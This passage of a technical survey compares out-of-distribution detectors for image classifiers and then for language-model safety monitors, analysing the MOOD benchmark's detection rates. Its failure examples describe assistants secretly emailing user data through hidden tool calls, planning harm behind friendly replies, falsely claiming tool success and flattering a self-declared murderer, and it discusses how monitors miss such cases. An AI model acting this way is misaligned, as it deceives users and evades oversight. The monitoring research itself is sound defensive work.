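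Changing the training method can also help one detector and hurt another. RegMixup, for example, blends pairs of pictures during training. When Zhang and colleagues used it for the 200-label ResNet-18, the near-OOD AUROC of maximum softmax probability rose from 83.34 to 84.13, but ASH's fell from 82.38 to 79.38.

### One architecture, 56 training recipes

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) isolates the effect of training by comparing 56 ImageNet classifiers that share the ResNet-50 architecture but were trained with different recipes. The researchers ran 21 detectors on each network with eight OOD datasets. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's summary, no detector was best for every recipe.

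Detectors also did not reliably perform better on more accurate networks. The table shows six of the recipes, with AUROC averaged over all detectors and OOD datasets.

| Training recipe | Classification accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial training (learns from adversarial examples) | 54.55% | 70.62 |
| Ordinary training | 76.19% | 89.07 |
| MixUp (blends pairs of pictures and their labels) | 77.55% | 84.13 |
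| AugMix (mixes several altered copies of a picture) | 77.63% | 89.72 |
| CutMix (pastes part of one picture into another) | 78.62% | 79.65 |
| TorchVision 2 (combines MixUp, CutMix and other methods) | 80.92% | 74.33 |

Mean AUROC rises with accuracy among the adversarially trained networks, peaks around ordinary training and AugMix, and drops for many of the most accurate networks. The drop is more than nine points for CutMix and almost 15 for TorchVision 2, the most accurate network, though Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe it as slight. Across all the networks, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC is only 0.04.

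Feature compression is a likely explanation. Krumpl and colleagues found that features became progressively more compressed from ordinary training, through MixUp and CutMix, to TorchVision 2. A classifier can discard much of the variation between images and still label them correctly, but a detector may need that variation to identify out-of-distribution images.

In practice, however, nobody runs 21 detectors and averages their scores, and a low mean may come from a few detectors that fail badly on that network. The table is therefore good evidence that a recipe affects detectors in general, but it doesn't show how well the best detector for each recipe performs.

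To measure how much the pairing of network and detector matters, Krumpl and colleagues used analysis of variance, which splits the spread in results by cause. Suppose detector A scores 90 on one network and 80 on another, while detector B scores 80 and 90. Both detectors average 85, as do both networks, so the whole spread comes from the pairing. In the real results, the shares were:

| Cause of the spread in AUROC | Share |
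|---|---|
| Category of OOD data | 34.22% |
| Pairing of network and detector | 21.05% |
| Network alone | 9.69% |
| Detector alone | 7.08% |
| Other combinations | 17.35% |
| Unexplained | 10.62% |

The pairing of detector and network accounts for about three times as much of the spread in results as the detector alone. When the researchers excluded the near-OOD data, on which most detectors did poorly, the pairing's share rose to about a third. A paper that reports a small lead for a new detector after testing it on only one network therefore omits one of the largest influences on the result.

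The OOD data fell into four categories: near, far, extreme (MNIST and FashionMNIST) and synthetic (the artificial pictures from NINCO's unit tests). Results often differed most between recipes on the last two, even though these should be easy for an ImageNet network. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that a network's final layers discard much of the simple visual information that would identify such pictures as OOD. As evidence, they point to the detector GRAM, which also uses earlier layers and was notably steady on both categories.

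### Tied winners

Across several networks and repeated training runs, the detector with the best average is often only slightly ahead of the others. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore look for a group of detectors tied for best. In their worked example, they compare how well six detectors separate the right and wrong answers of CIFAR-10 networks. They trained the networks in three ways, with five runs each, and ranked the detectors in each of the 15 runs by AUGRC, the combined score for classifier and monitor described earlier.

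| Detector | AUGRC in one run (lower is better) | Rank in that run | Average rank over 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN (how widely the softmax probabilities spread) | 4.619 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Learned confidence (an extra output of the network) | 4.453 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 4.737 | 3 | 3.07 |
| CTM (angle between features and a label's weights) | 5.479 | 4 | 3.93 |
| fDBD (distance from the borders between labels) | 5.677 | 5 | 4.60 |
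| Energy | 5.811 | 6 | 5.53 |

The Friedman test first checks whether there is any real difference to explain. If the detectors were equally good, each average rank would be close to 3.5, the middle of six. The test adds up the squared distances from that middle value:

$$Q = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_j\left(\bar R_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, $k$ the number of detectors and $\bar R_j$ the average rank of detector $j$. With 15 runs and six detectors, $Q$ is about 46. By chance alone, $Q$ would exceed 11 only about 5% of the time, so the detectors differ.

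The Conover test then compares them in pairs. It divides the gap between two average ranks by a standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}\cdot\frac{N(k-1)-Q}{(N-1)(k-1)}}$$

The second fraction shrinks as the runs agree more closely on the order, so a smaller gap is then enough for statistical significance. The standard error here is 0.44, and a gap has to be about twice that, or 0.874, to be significant at the 5% level.

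GEN and learned confidence are 0.53 apart, so they tie. Learned confidence and maximum softmax probability are 0.867 apart and barely tie, but GEN and maximum softmax probability are 1.40 apart and don't. Because two detectors can each tie with a third without tying with each other, the researchers form groups in which every pair ties. The best such group is GEN and learned confidence.

The paper's appendix omits the second fraction from the standard error formula. Without it, the standard error would be 0.68, and energy and fDBD, which are 0.93 apart, would tie. The published groups separate the two detectors, as the full formula does, so the omission is probably only in the write-up.

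Ranks let us combine datasets with very different scores, but they discard the size of each difference. In the run above, the top three detectors are within 0.3 of one another and the fourth is another 0.7 behind, yet each step counts as one rank. Repeating the same training many times makes small differences statistically significant, but it doesn't show that they would hold on a new dataset.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also checked whether their winners depended on using AUGRC. When they used FPR95 for the OOD tests instead, the AUGRC winner was still among the tied winners in 83% of the 48 combinations of network, ID dataset and OOD level. The groups of tied winners grew from an average of 2.5 detectors to 4.1, because detectors are harder to tell apart at a single threshold.

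### The leaders on each kind of network

The full study compares 22 detectors on two main architectures: VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a ViT trained first on ImageNet and then on the ID dataset. The ID datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad labels, and TinyImageNet. The OOD levels are the near, mid and far groups derived from CLIP distances.

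On VGG-13, energy and MaxLogit, which the paper calls margin-based, won most often on near-OOD data. NNGuide, which multiplies the energy-based score by a measure of similarity to training images, was often among the winners too. CTM and fDBD, which use the geometry of the features, were more competitive on mid and far data, although energy still often won on mid data.

The pattern on the ViT was different. No type of detector dominated on near-OOD data. On mid-OOD data, kernel PCA reconstruction error was among the best detectors for three of the four ID datasets. On far-OOD data, the best detectors were mainly Residual, ViM and pNML. pNML estimates how much the prediction would change if the network could refit its last layer to each possible label.

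CIFAR-10 shows how little the two lists can have in common:

| OOD level | Tied winners on VGG-13 | Tied winners on the ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, MaxLogit, NNGuide | PCA reconstruction error, pNML |
| Mid | Energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | Energy, NeCo | Residual, ViM, pNML |

No detector appears in both columns, although both columns use the same ID and OOD images. NeCo, the only new name, measures how much of a feature vector lies along the main directions of the training features.

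CIFAR-10 is also an exception to the paper's general pattern, since energy stays among the best detectors on VGG-13 at every level. CIFAR-100 fits the pattern better: CTM, NNGuide and fDBD performed best on mid data, and fDBD alone performed best on far data. The shift from margin-based to geometry-based detectors is a reasonable first guess for a similar convolutional network, but it doesn't always hold.

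Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier explain the difference between the architectures by neural collapse. Late in training, the features of each label often gather tightly around their average, and that average lines up with the weights the last layer uses for the label. On their measure of misalignment, VGG-13 scored between 0.03 and 0.13 for the four ID datasets, and the ViT between 0.85 and 1.27. CTM scores a picture by the angle between its features and the nearest label's weights:

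$$\text{CTM} = \max_k \frac{w_k \cdot h}{\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the feature vector and $w_k$ holds the weights for label $k$. A low value is a good sign of novelty when familiar features line up with their weights, but otherwise familiar pictures can get low values too. CTM also has an advantage on far data because it ignores the length of the feature vector, which can cause errors in the energy detector.

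This account fits the results, but the comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training, because only the ViT was pretrained on ImageNet. The ViT's near-OOD results also have the pretraining problem described earlier, because its pretraining data may have included larger versions of many of the TinyImageNet pictures that are used as unfamiliar images in the test.

A change that improves a detector on one network may make it worse on another. The researchers tried removing the part of a picture's features that didn't fit the main patterns of its predicted label. For a detector based on Rényi entropy, another measure of how widely the softmax probabilities spread, this improved AUGRC in 24 of 32 comparisons on the ViT but worsened it in 79 of 96 on VGG-13.

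### Predicting a shortlist

If the network's geometry determines which detectors work, a tester might be able to choose a detector based on the geometry, without any OOD data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier first checked for a link by comparing, for every pair of networks trained in the same way, how much the geometry differed with how much the detector rankings differed. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.70, depending on the type of network and training.

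They then took eight measurements of neural collapse from each VGG-13 network and fitted a small statistical model for each detector to predict whether that detector would be among the winners. They applied these models to 56 ResNet-18 networks without refitting, which produced a shortlist of about eight of the 22 detectors for each network.

They scored a shortlist by its regret, the gap in AUGRC between the best detector on the list and the best of all 22. These are the average regrets, and lower is better:

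| Choice | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use CTM | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Predicted shortlist | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The paper emphasises that the shortlist cuts regret by 55% to 80% compared with CTM, the strongest single detector. But a list of eight detectors has an obvious advantage over a list of one, especially when the score is calculated as if the tester will pick the best detector on it. The random shortlist is a fairer comparison, and the reduction against it is still useful, at about 36% on near and mid data and 65% on far data.

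The tester also has to choose from the eight, and the method has no rule for choosing. Running all eight together wouldn't guarantee the same result, because someone would have to decide what to do when their results conflicted.

On 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned ViTs, a random shortlist did about as well as the predicted one. On networks that had learned their features without labels, the prediction failed for far-OOD data. The measurements therefore helped only when the new network was closely related to the ones used to fit the models, and testers still need OOD data for any other network.

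### Hardware and code

A detector can give different results on the same network, as Monitizer's Mahalanobis detectors did on different hardware. Their formula divides each feature's squared deviation by its variance in the training data, so it is sensitive to rounding when that variance is tiny. Suppose one machine calculates a variance of 0.000001 and another calculates 0.000002. A deviation of 0.01 then adds 100 to the score on the first machine and 50 on the second. With many such features, rounding error can easily change how the detector ranks the pictures.

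Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ran every job for a given architecture on the same type of graphics card to avoid differences caused by hardware. Anyone who plans to run a detector on a car's processor should repeat at least part of the test on that processor.

Detectors with the same name may also use different formulas. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's CTM compares features with the last layer's weights, while the original uses each label's average features. Krumpl and colleagues chose a modified version of the OpenOOD software partly because its GRAM code follows the original method more closely. GRAM did poorly in Zhang and colleagues' results, with a near-OOD AUROC of 61.70 on ImageNet, and the older code may partly explain this.

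### A procedure for a fair comparison

The following steps keep the detector separate from everything else that could explain a difference:

1. Save the trained network and run every detector on exactly the same copy, with the same picture preparation, software version and type of hardware.
2. Use the same ID and OOD pictures for every detector, and state whether the ID group includes pictures the network gets wrong. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier leave them out of their OOD tests. Krumpl and colleagues found that most detectors score higher without them, so results from the two kinds of test aren't comparable.
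3. Tune every detector again for each network, on the same tuning data and with a similar number of attempts. Default settings usually suit an ordinary training recipe and may put a detector at a disadvantage on any other.
4. Give every detector the same extra data, or compare those that use it separately. Outlier exposure, which trains the network on examples of OOD pictures, scored 88.30 on CIFAR-100's near-OOD data in Zhang and colleagues' test, over seven points above any other method. They attribute this to training examples that resembled one of the test sets.
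5. Change one thing at a time: first the random seed, then the training recipe, the architecture and the ID dataset.
6. Report each novelty class for each network, and list tied winners together.

The random seed sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training pictures. How many seeds a tester needs depends on how much the detector's results vary between runs. Zhang and colleagues used three on everything except the full ImageNet, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used five for their main networks. For $n$ runs with standard deviation $s$, the margin of error for the average is $t\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $t$ is a constant that shrinks as $n$ grows. With the standard deviations that Zhang and colleagues report for near-OOD data on CIFAR-10, the 95% margins in AUROC points would be:

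| Runs | Nearest neighbour ($s$ = 0.20) | Mahalanobis ($s$ = 2.40) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±0.50 | ±5.96 |
| 5 | ±0.25 | ±2.98 |
| 10 | ±0.14 | ±1.72 |

Three runs are more than enough to evaluate the nearest-neighbour detector but far too few for Mahalanobis. In the same test, Mahalanobis scored 84.20 and ODIN scored 82.87, but with only three runs we can't tell whether the gap is due to chance.

Comparing two detectors on the same networks and taking the difference in each run is more efficient, because a poor network may lower both scores. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test suits this comparison, but with five runs its lowest possible p-value is 2/2⁵, or 6.25%, so it can't reach the usual 5% level even if one detector wins every time. With six runs the lowest possible p-value is 3.1%, so six is a sensible minimum for a claim about one dataset and one recipe.

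Beyond that, training with other recipes is probably a better use of computing time than running more seeds. Krumpl and colleagues' list includes adversarial training with an attack of size zero, which amounts to a second ordinary training run. Its mean AUROC was 88.90, compared with 89.07 for the first, while the 56 networks ranged from 70.62 to 89.72. Single detectors may vary more between runs than this average does, but the gap between the two runs is far smaller than the range across networks. For ImageNet, where retraining takes a lot of computation, a tester can download existing networks trained with different recipes.

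Someone protecting a single network only has to test the candidate detectors on that network, with the novelty classes likely to appear in its inputs. But they have to repeat the comparison after every retraining, even if the architecture and the ID data stay the same.

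## Testing language-model monitors by type of failure

Monitors for language models classify conversations instead of pictures. The usual kind is a guard model, a classifier trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Nobody can list in advance every way a chatbot might go wrong, so a guard model will eventually receive conversations with failures unlike any in its training data. An OOD detector might catch some of these because they are unfamiliar.

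MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark from May 2026, tests language-model monitors by type of failure. It is unrelated to the materials benchmark of the same name. A miss is an unsafe conversation that raises no alarm. Any alarm on a safe conversation counts as false, however unusual the conversation is, so the benchmark is closer to a test of error detection than of novelty detection.

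### Failures that are new to the monitor

Off-the-shelf guard models are trained on huge safety datasets, so a tester can rarely be sure that a failure is new to them. MOOD therefore trains its own monitors on a restricted set of conversations and tests them on seven types of failure excluded from that set.

To check the separation, they gave another language model a description of each type and asked it to find matching conversations. It matched 98.0% of the jailbreak test conversations but only 2.9% of the guard model's training conversations. The separation was weakest for "controlling" responses, at 92.8% and 7.8%. The creators attribute most of the training matches to mistakes by the judging model. They may be right, but the guard model also catches controlling responses more often than any other type, so even a small real overlap would matter.

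Because the training set is restricted, MOOD's detection rates measure how well a method copes with a failure that its developers didn't foresee. They don't show how well current products perform, since a commercial guard model has probably seen many jailbreaks and would catch more of them.

The seven types fall roughly into two groups:

| What looks unusual | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Jailbreak | The user hides a harmful request in a simple cipher |
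| Prompt | Missing-tool deception | The assistant claims to have created a playlist after the software returned an error |
| Prompt | Hidden tool call | The user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant secretly emails the user's data to someone |
| Prompt | Insecure code | The assistant completes a web application but leaves its database open to attack |
| Response | Scheming | The assistant writes out a plan to harm the user, then gives friendly-sounding advice |
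| Response | Extreme sycophancy | The assistant congratulates a user who claims to have murdered 13 people |
| Response | Controlling | The assistant nudges the user into lying and making a scene in a shop |

The prompts for the two tool types and insecure code are unusual only because they contain a list of tools or a programming task. The harm is in the response, so these conversations differ from the training data in two ways. If a detector flags one, a tester can't tell whether it reacted to the deception or to the format. Honest tool use and secure code would make good controls, like BROAD's single-object COCO pictures.

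### Combining two scores

In the tests, each monitor uses a single threshold for every type of failure, set so that 1% of familiar, safe conversations raise an alarm. This avoids the problem of a threshold that changes with the test set.

They tried adding two OOD detectors to the guard model. One uses perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations finds the next word hard to predict. The other calculates the Mahalanobis distance of a conversation from the safe training conversations, using the guard model's own features. The combined score is

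$$S = S_{\text{guard}} + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is needed because the scores have different scales. Mahalanobis distances here are typically between 50 and 100, while the guard model's scores are much smaller. Suppose one conversation has a guard score of 2 and a distance of 60, and another has a guard score of −1 and a distance of 95. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the totals are 8 and 8.5, so the second conversation ranks as more suspicious even though the guard model rated it safer.

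The value of $\lambda$ is the largest that didn't reduce the detection rate on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. None of the seven new types were used to choose it, which keeps the test fair. But the familiar unsafe test conversations were used, so a combined monitor can't do worse than the guard model on that set.

*AdaptiveGuard*, a guardrail from 2025, measures an input's Mahalanobis distance to both the safe and the unsafe training examples, and flags the input as OOD if it is far from both. An operator can then treat unfamiliar inputs differently from unsafe ones, which a single combined score doesn't allow.

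### Detection rates for one guard model

These are the results for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. The last row is calculated from the rows above and is not a published figure.

| Test set | Guard model | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
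| Missing-tool deception | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven new types | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

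The guard model's average of 38.8% isn't close to its result on most types of failure. It catches 82.7% of controlling responses but almost no deceptive tool use and no insecure code.

The published average also includes the familiar unsafe conversations, which aren't OOD. Without them, the guard model's average drops to 31.3% and the best combination's drops from 45.7% to 39.2%. The improvement from adding both detectors rises slightly, from 6.9 to 7.9 percentage points, because the familiar set left almost no room for it. The published average therefore overstates how well the monitors catch new failures, but slightly understates how much the detectors help.

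Adding both the Mahalanobis and perplexity detectors to the guard model gives the highest average, about one point above adding Mahalanobis alone. But using both does worse than Mahalanobis alone on all three of the hardest failure types. The average detection rate on those three drops from 4.3% to 1.2%, about the same as for the guard model by itself.

Which of the two combinations is better therefore depends on how the failure types are weighted. Both detectors together lead by 4.25 points on the four easier types, and Mahalanobis alone leads by 3.2 on the three hardest. If the hardest three made up more than about 57% of new failures, Mahalanobis alone would catch more in total. That share might be plausible for a coding assistant that uses tools all day, although 4.3% would still be a poor detection rate.

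The ranking also changes across the six base models tested, three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. Mahalanobis alone had the higher published average on the largest model in each family, with 43.0% against 40.8% for Gemma 2 27B and 43.6% against 43.5% for Qwen2.5 32B.

### A small monitor against a large one

The researchers emphasise that OOD detection can help more than a bigger guard model. With both detectors, the smallest Qwen2.5 model (1.5 billion parameters) averages 36.7%, while the guard model with 32 billion parameters averages 36.0%. The claim still holds without the familiar conversations, where the averages are 29.9% and 28.5%.

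A developer who replaced the large guard model with the small combination would keep about the same average but miss a different mix of failures. The small combination catches more scheming (43.3% against 24.8%) and slightly more jailbreaks, but fewer controlling responses (74.2% against 86.3%). Both catch less than 1% of each of the three hardest types.

An ensemble of five guard models did poorly, averaging 37.1%. It used the highest of the five scores, in the hope that the models would disagree about unfamiliar conversations. But their scores were highly correlated, so the ensemble behaved much like a single guard model.

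They also asked instruction-tuned language models to rate each conversation in words. Ratings of how well a conversation followed a set of rules averaged 18.2% on Gemma 2 9B. A few safe conversations received very bad ratings, so keeping false alarms at 1% required a very strict threshold. Barrett, Bajaj and Kingan (2025) also found in *Can LLMs Find a Needle in a Haystack?* that language models detect anomalies markedly worse without supervision.

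### Why perplexity misses deceptive tool use

In one test conversation, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator. The perplexity detector averages over every token (a word or part of a word). The absurd call is short and the words around it are ordinary, so it has little effect on the average.

Suppose a conversation has 210 tokens, most with a perplexity of 5. If 10 tokens have a perplexity of 50, the average is about 7. If 60 tokens do, as might happen when an assistant flatters the user throughout, the average is about 18. This fits the table, where perplexity helps more with sycophancy than Mahalanobis does but makes hidden tool calls harder to catch. Using the highest perplexity in any short passage might help, though rare names and numbers would then probably cause more false alarms.

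### Training on other types of failure

A developer could also train the guard model on more varied examples. The creators tested this by adding some of the new types to the training data and measuring detection on the others. This is similar to the grid of tuning and test classes suggested earlier for image detectors.

Adding hidden tool calls raised detection of missing-tool deception from 0.6% to 28.4%, which isn't surprising because the types are so similar. Adding jailbreaks raised detection of hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 20.8%, which is harder to explain by similarity.

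They then trained a guard model on six new types and tested it on the seventh, repeating this for each type. To see whether variety itself helped, they compared this model with a "union" of six guard models, each trained with one extra type. The union raised an alarm if any of the six did. On Gemma 2 9B, the single model caught 81.6% of scheming and the union caught 58.4%. The union did better on jailbreaks, catching 68.6% against the single model's 61.2%. The researchers conclude that more varied data helps with some types but isn't a reliable solution.

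This comparison is a little unfair to the single model. Each of the union's six members was allowed false alarms on 1% of safe conversations, so the union could raise them on up to 6%, while the single model had to stay at 1%. This difference probably makes varied data look less useful than it is.

The seven single models also average 51.8% on the types they hadn't seen, above the 39.2% for the restricted guard model with both OOD detectors. They do much better on scheming and deceptive tool use, while the OOD detectors do better on jailbreaks and slightly better on sycophancy and controlling responses. Part of the 51.8% comes from the similarity between the two tool types. Still, a developer with examples of several failures should train on them and then test what an OOD detector adds. Both approaches missed almost all insecure code, and the guard model trained on the other six types scored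 1.9% on it.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Unfamiliar conversations can be harmless, so a test also needs a class of benign novelty, made up of inputs that differ from the training data but don't need an alarm. MOOD uses safe conversations translated into Swahili. The monitors keep the thresholds that flag 1% of familiar safe conversations:

| Monitor | False alarms in Swahili |
|---|---|
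| Guard model | 0.0% |
| Guard + perplexity | 10.9% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| Guard + both | 97.8% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

The guard model with Mahalanobis distance flags nearly every harmless joke or recipe in Swahili but only 1.8% of the insecure code. It is working properly as an OOD detector, because Swahili is unlike the training data, but it would be useless to Swahili speakers as a safety monitor.

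The guard model's 0.0% may not be a success, because a monitor that ignored everything written in Swahili would get the same score. To rule this out, a tester would also need a set of unsafe Swahili conversations, which MOOD doesn't have.

### What 20 examples can repair

Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data reduced its false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, while its average detection rate stayed at 44.8%.

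A few training examples can have a large effect because Mahalanobis distance depends on how much the training features vary in each direction. Suppose the detector learned from 10,000 conversations with a variance of 1 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 30 units from the mean in that direction. Adding 20 of them to the training data raises the variance to about 2.8, which reduces a new Swahili conversation's distance from 30 to about 18.

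The repair also reduces the distance for any other conversation in that direction, including an unsafe one, so a harmful request in Swahili may be easier to get past the monitor. The unchanged 44.8% average doesn't rule this out, because none of the test sets in that average consists of unsafe Swahili conversations.

The repair also depends on someone noticing the false alarms, being able to read the flagged conversations and correctly judging them harmless. This is easy when a whole language triggers the alarm and a speaker is available. It would be much harder if the unfamiliar conversations included both harmless and harmful ones, as conversations involving an unfamiliar programming tool might.

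Even after the repair, the false alarm rate in Swahili is more than seven times the intended 1%. If 500 of 10,000 safe conversations were in Swahili and the rest were familiar, the monitor would raise about 587 false alarms before the repair and 133 after it. The repair covers only novelty that someone has already found, so the false alarm rate for the next unfamiliar language could again start near 98%.

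### Harm and language in other tests

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, built a guardrail called T3 that learns only from safe prompts. It turns each prompt into embeddings with three separate networks, compares its nearest neighbours with those of safe prompts, and flags prompts that don't fit. Their results for one version of T3 and for PolyGuard, a conventional guard model, also vary greatly by test set:

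| Harmful prompts | AUROC, T3 | AUROC, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 99.4 | 78.3 |
| AdvBench (direct attacks) | 95.8 | 86.7 |
| JailbreakBench | 86.2 | 79.0 |
| HarmBench | 81.0 | 86.0 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| XSTest | 58.0 | 80.1 |

T3 is far better on offensive posts, perhaps because they look very different from polite requests for help. But PolyGuard ranks the prompts better on three of the five attack sets, so the paper's claim that T3 gives a substantially more robust defence against attacks is too broad. T3 does raise fewer false alarms on most of these sets when both methods must catch 95% of the harmful prompts.

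Ganguly and colleagues also tried an especially hard case, in which the safe and harmful examples were alternative responses to the same prompts and sometimes differed by a single word. T3 and every other method scored close to chance. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of profanity in the "safe" responses, and conclude that T3 depends on a carefully chosen set of safe examples.

On one benchmark, the same version of T3 has an AUROC between 97.7 and 98.2 in all 14 languages, and the researchers conclude that harmful content has the same geometric signature in every language. But the OOD prompts in this test are harmful prompts in each language, so a detector that reacted to unfamiliar languages would also score high. MOOD's Swahili result makes it a serious possibility that T3 does this. Testing it on harmless prompts in the same 14 languages would settle the question.

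*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tests whether probes, small classifiers that read a language model's hidden layers, can detect that the model has met a malicious instruction in outside material such as a tool's output. The researchers made a Chinese version of an English benchmark with the same structure, and probes trained in either language worked well in the other. Because these probes learn from labelled examples of one known attack, a change of language doesn't necessarily trigger them, but they are also a poor substitute for a detector of unforeseen failures.

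*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with very long inputs and many-turn conversations. Both are common in ordinary use, and each could be a benign novelty class, alongside changes of language.

### Putting the failures in order

MOOD sorts failures by kind but doesn't order them by distance. The closest it comes is a plot of the guard model's features for Qwen2.5 32B, where familiar conversations lie mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophancy and controlling responses also lie near that line, while deceptive tool use and insecure code lie farther away.

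Adding Mahalanobis helped most with the types farthest from the line, but only in relative terms. Detection of insecure code rose from 0.0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative increase but a small one in practice, while detection of jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%. Despite their distance, the types farthest from the line are also the ones the monitor misses most often.

The guard model's features aren't a neutral measure of distance either, because a network can discard differences that didn't matter in its training. A tester could instead compute distances with a separate text-embedding network, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did for pictures with CLIP. But with only seven types, the rank correlation between distance and detection rate would have to be at least 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. One type can also change the average a lot. Leaving out the "controlling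 responses" type lowers the guard model's average on new types from 31.3% to 22.8%.

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a related test, does have levels. It tests models that answer questions about pictures, using about 22,000 simple and 18,000 hard OOD examples. An example is a candidate for the hard level if several separate networks all classify it as OOD, and for the simple level if only some of them do. The test measures how well the models answer, not whether a monitor detects the unfamiliar input, but the same examples could also be used to test monitors.

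*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) instead tests detectors of AI-written text by changing more things at once. In the milder test only the topic is new, while in the harsher one the text comes from another benchmark, so the topic and the AI that wrote it may both be new. With false alarms limited to 1%, the detectors catch a far smaller share of AI-written text on other benchmarks than on the familiar one, and in several cases they catch almost none. MOOD could use similar steps for tool use, starting with honest calls to familiar tools, then honest calls to new ones, and then deceptive calls to both.
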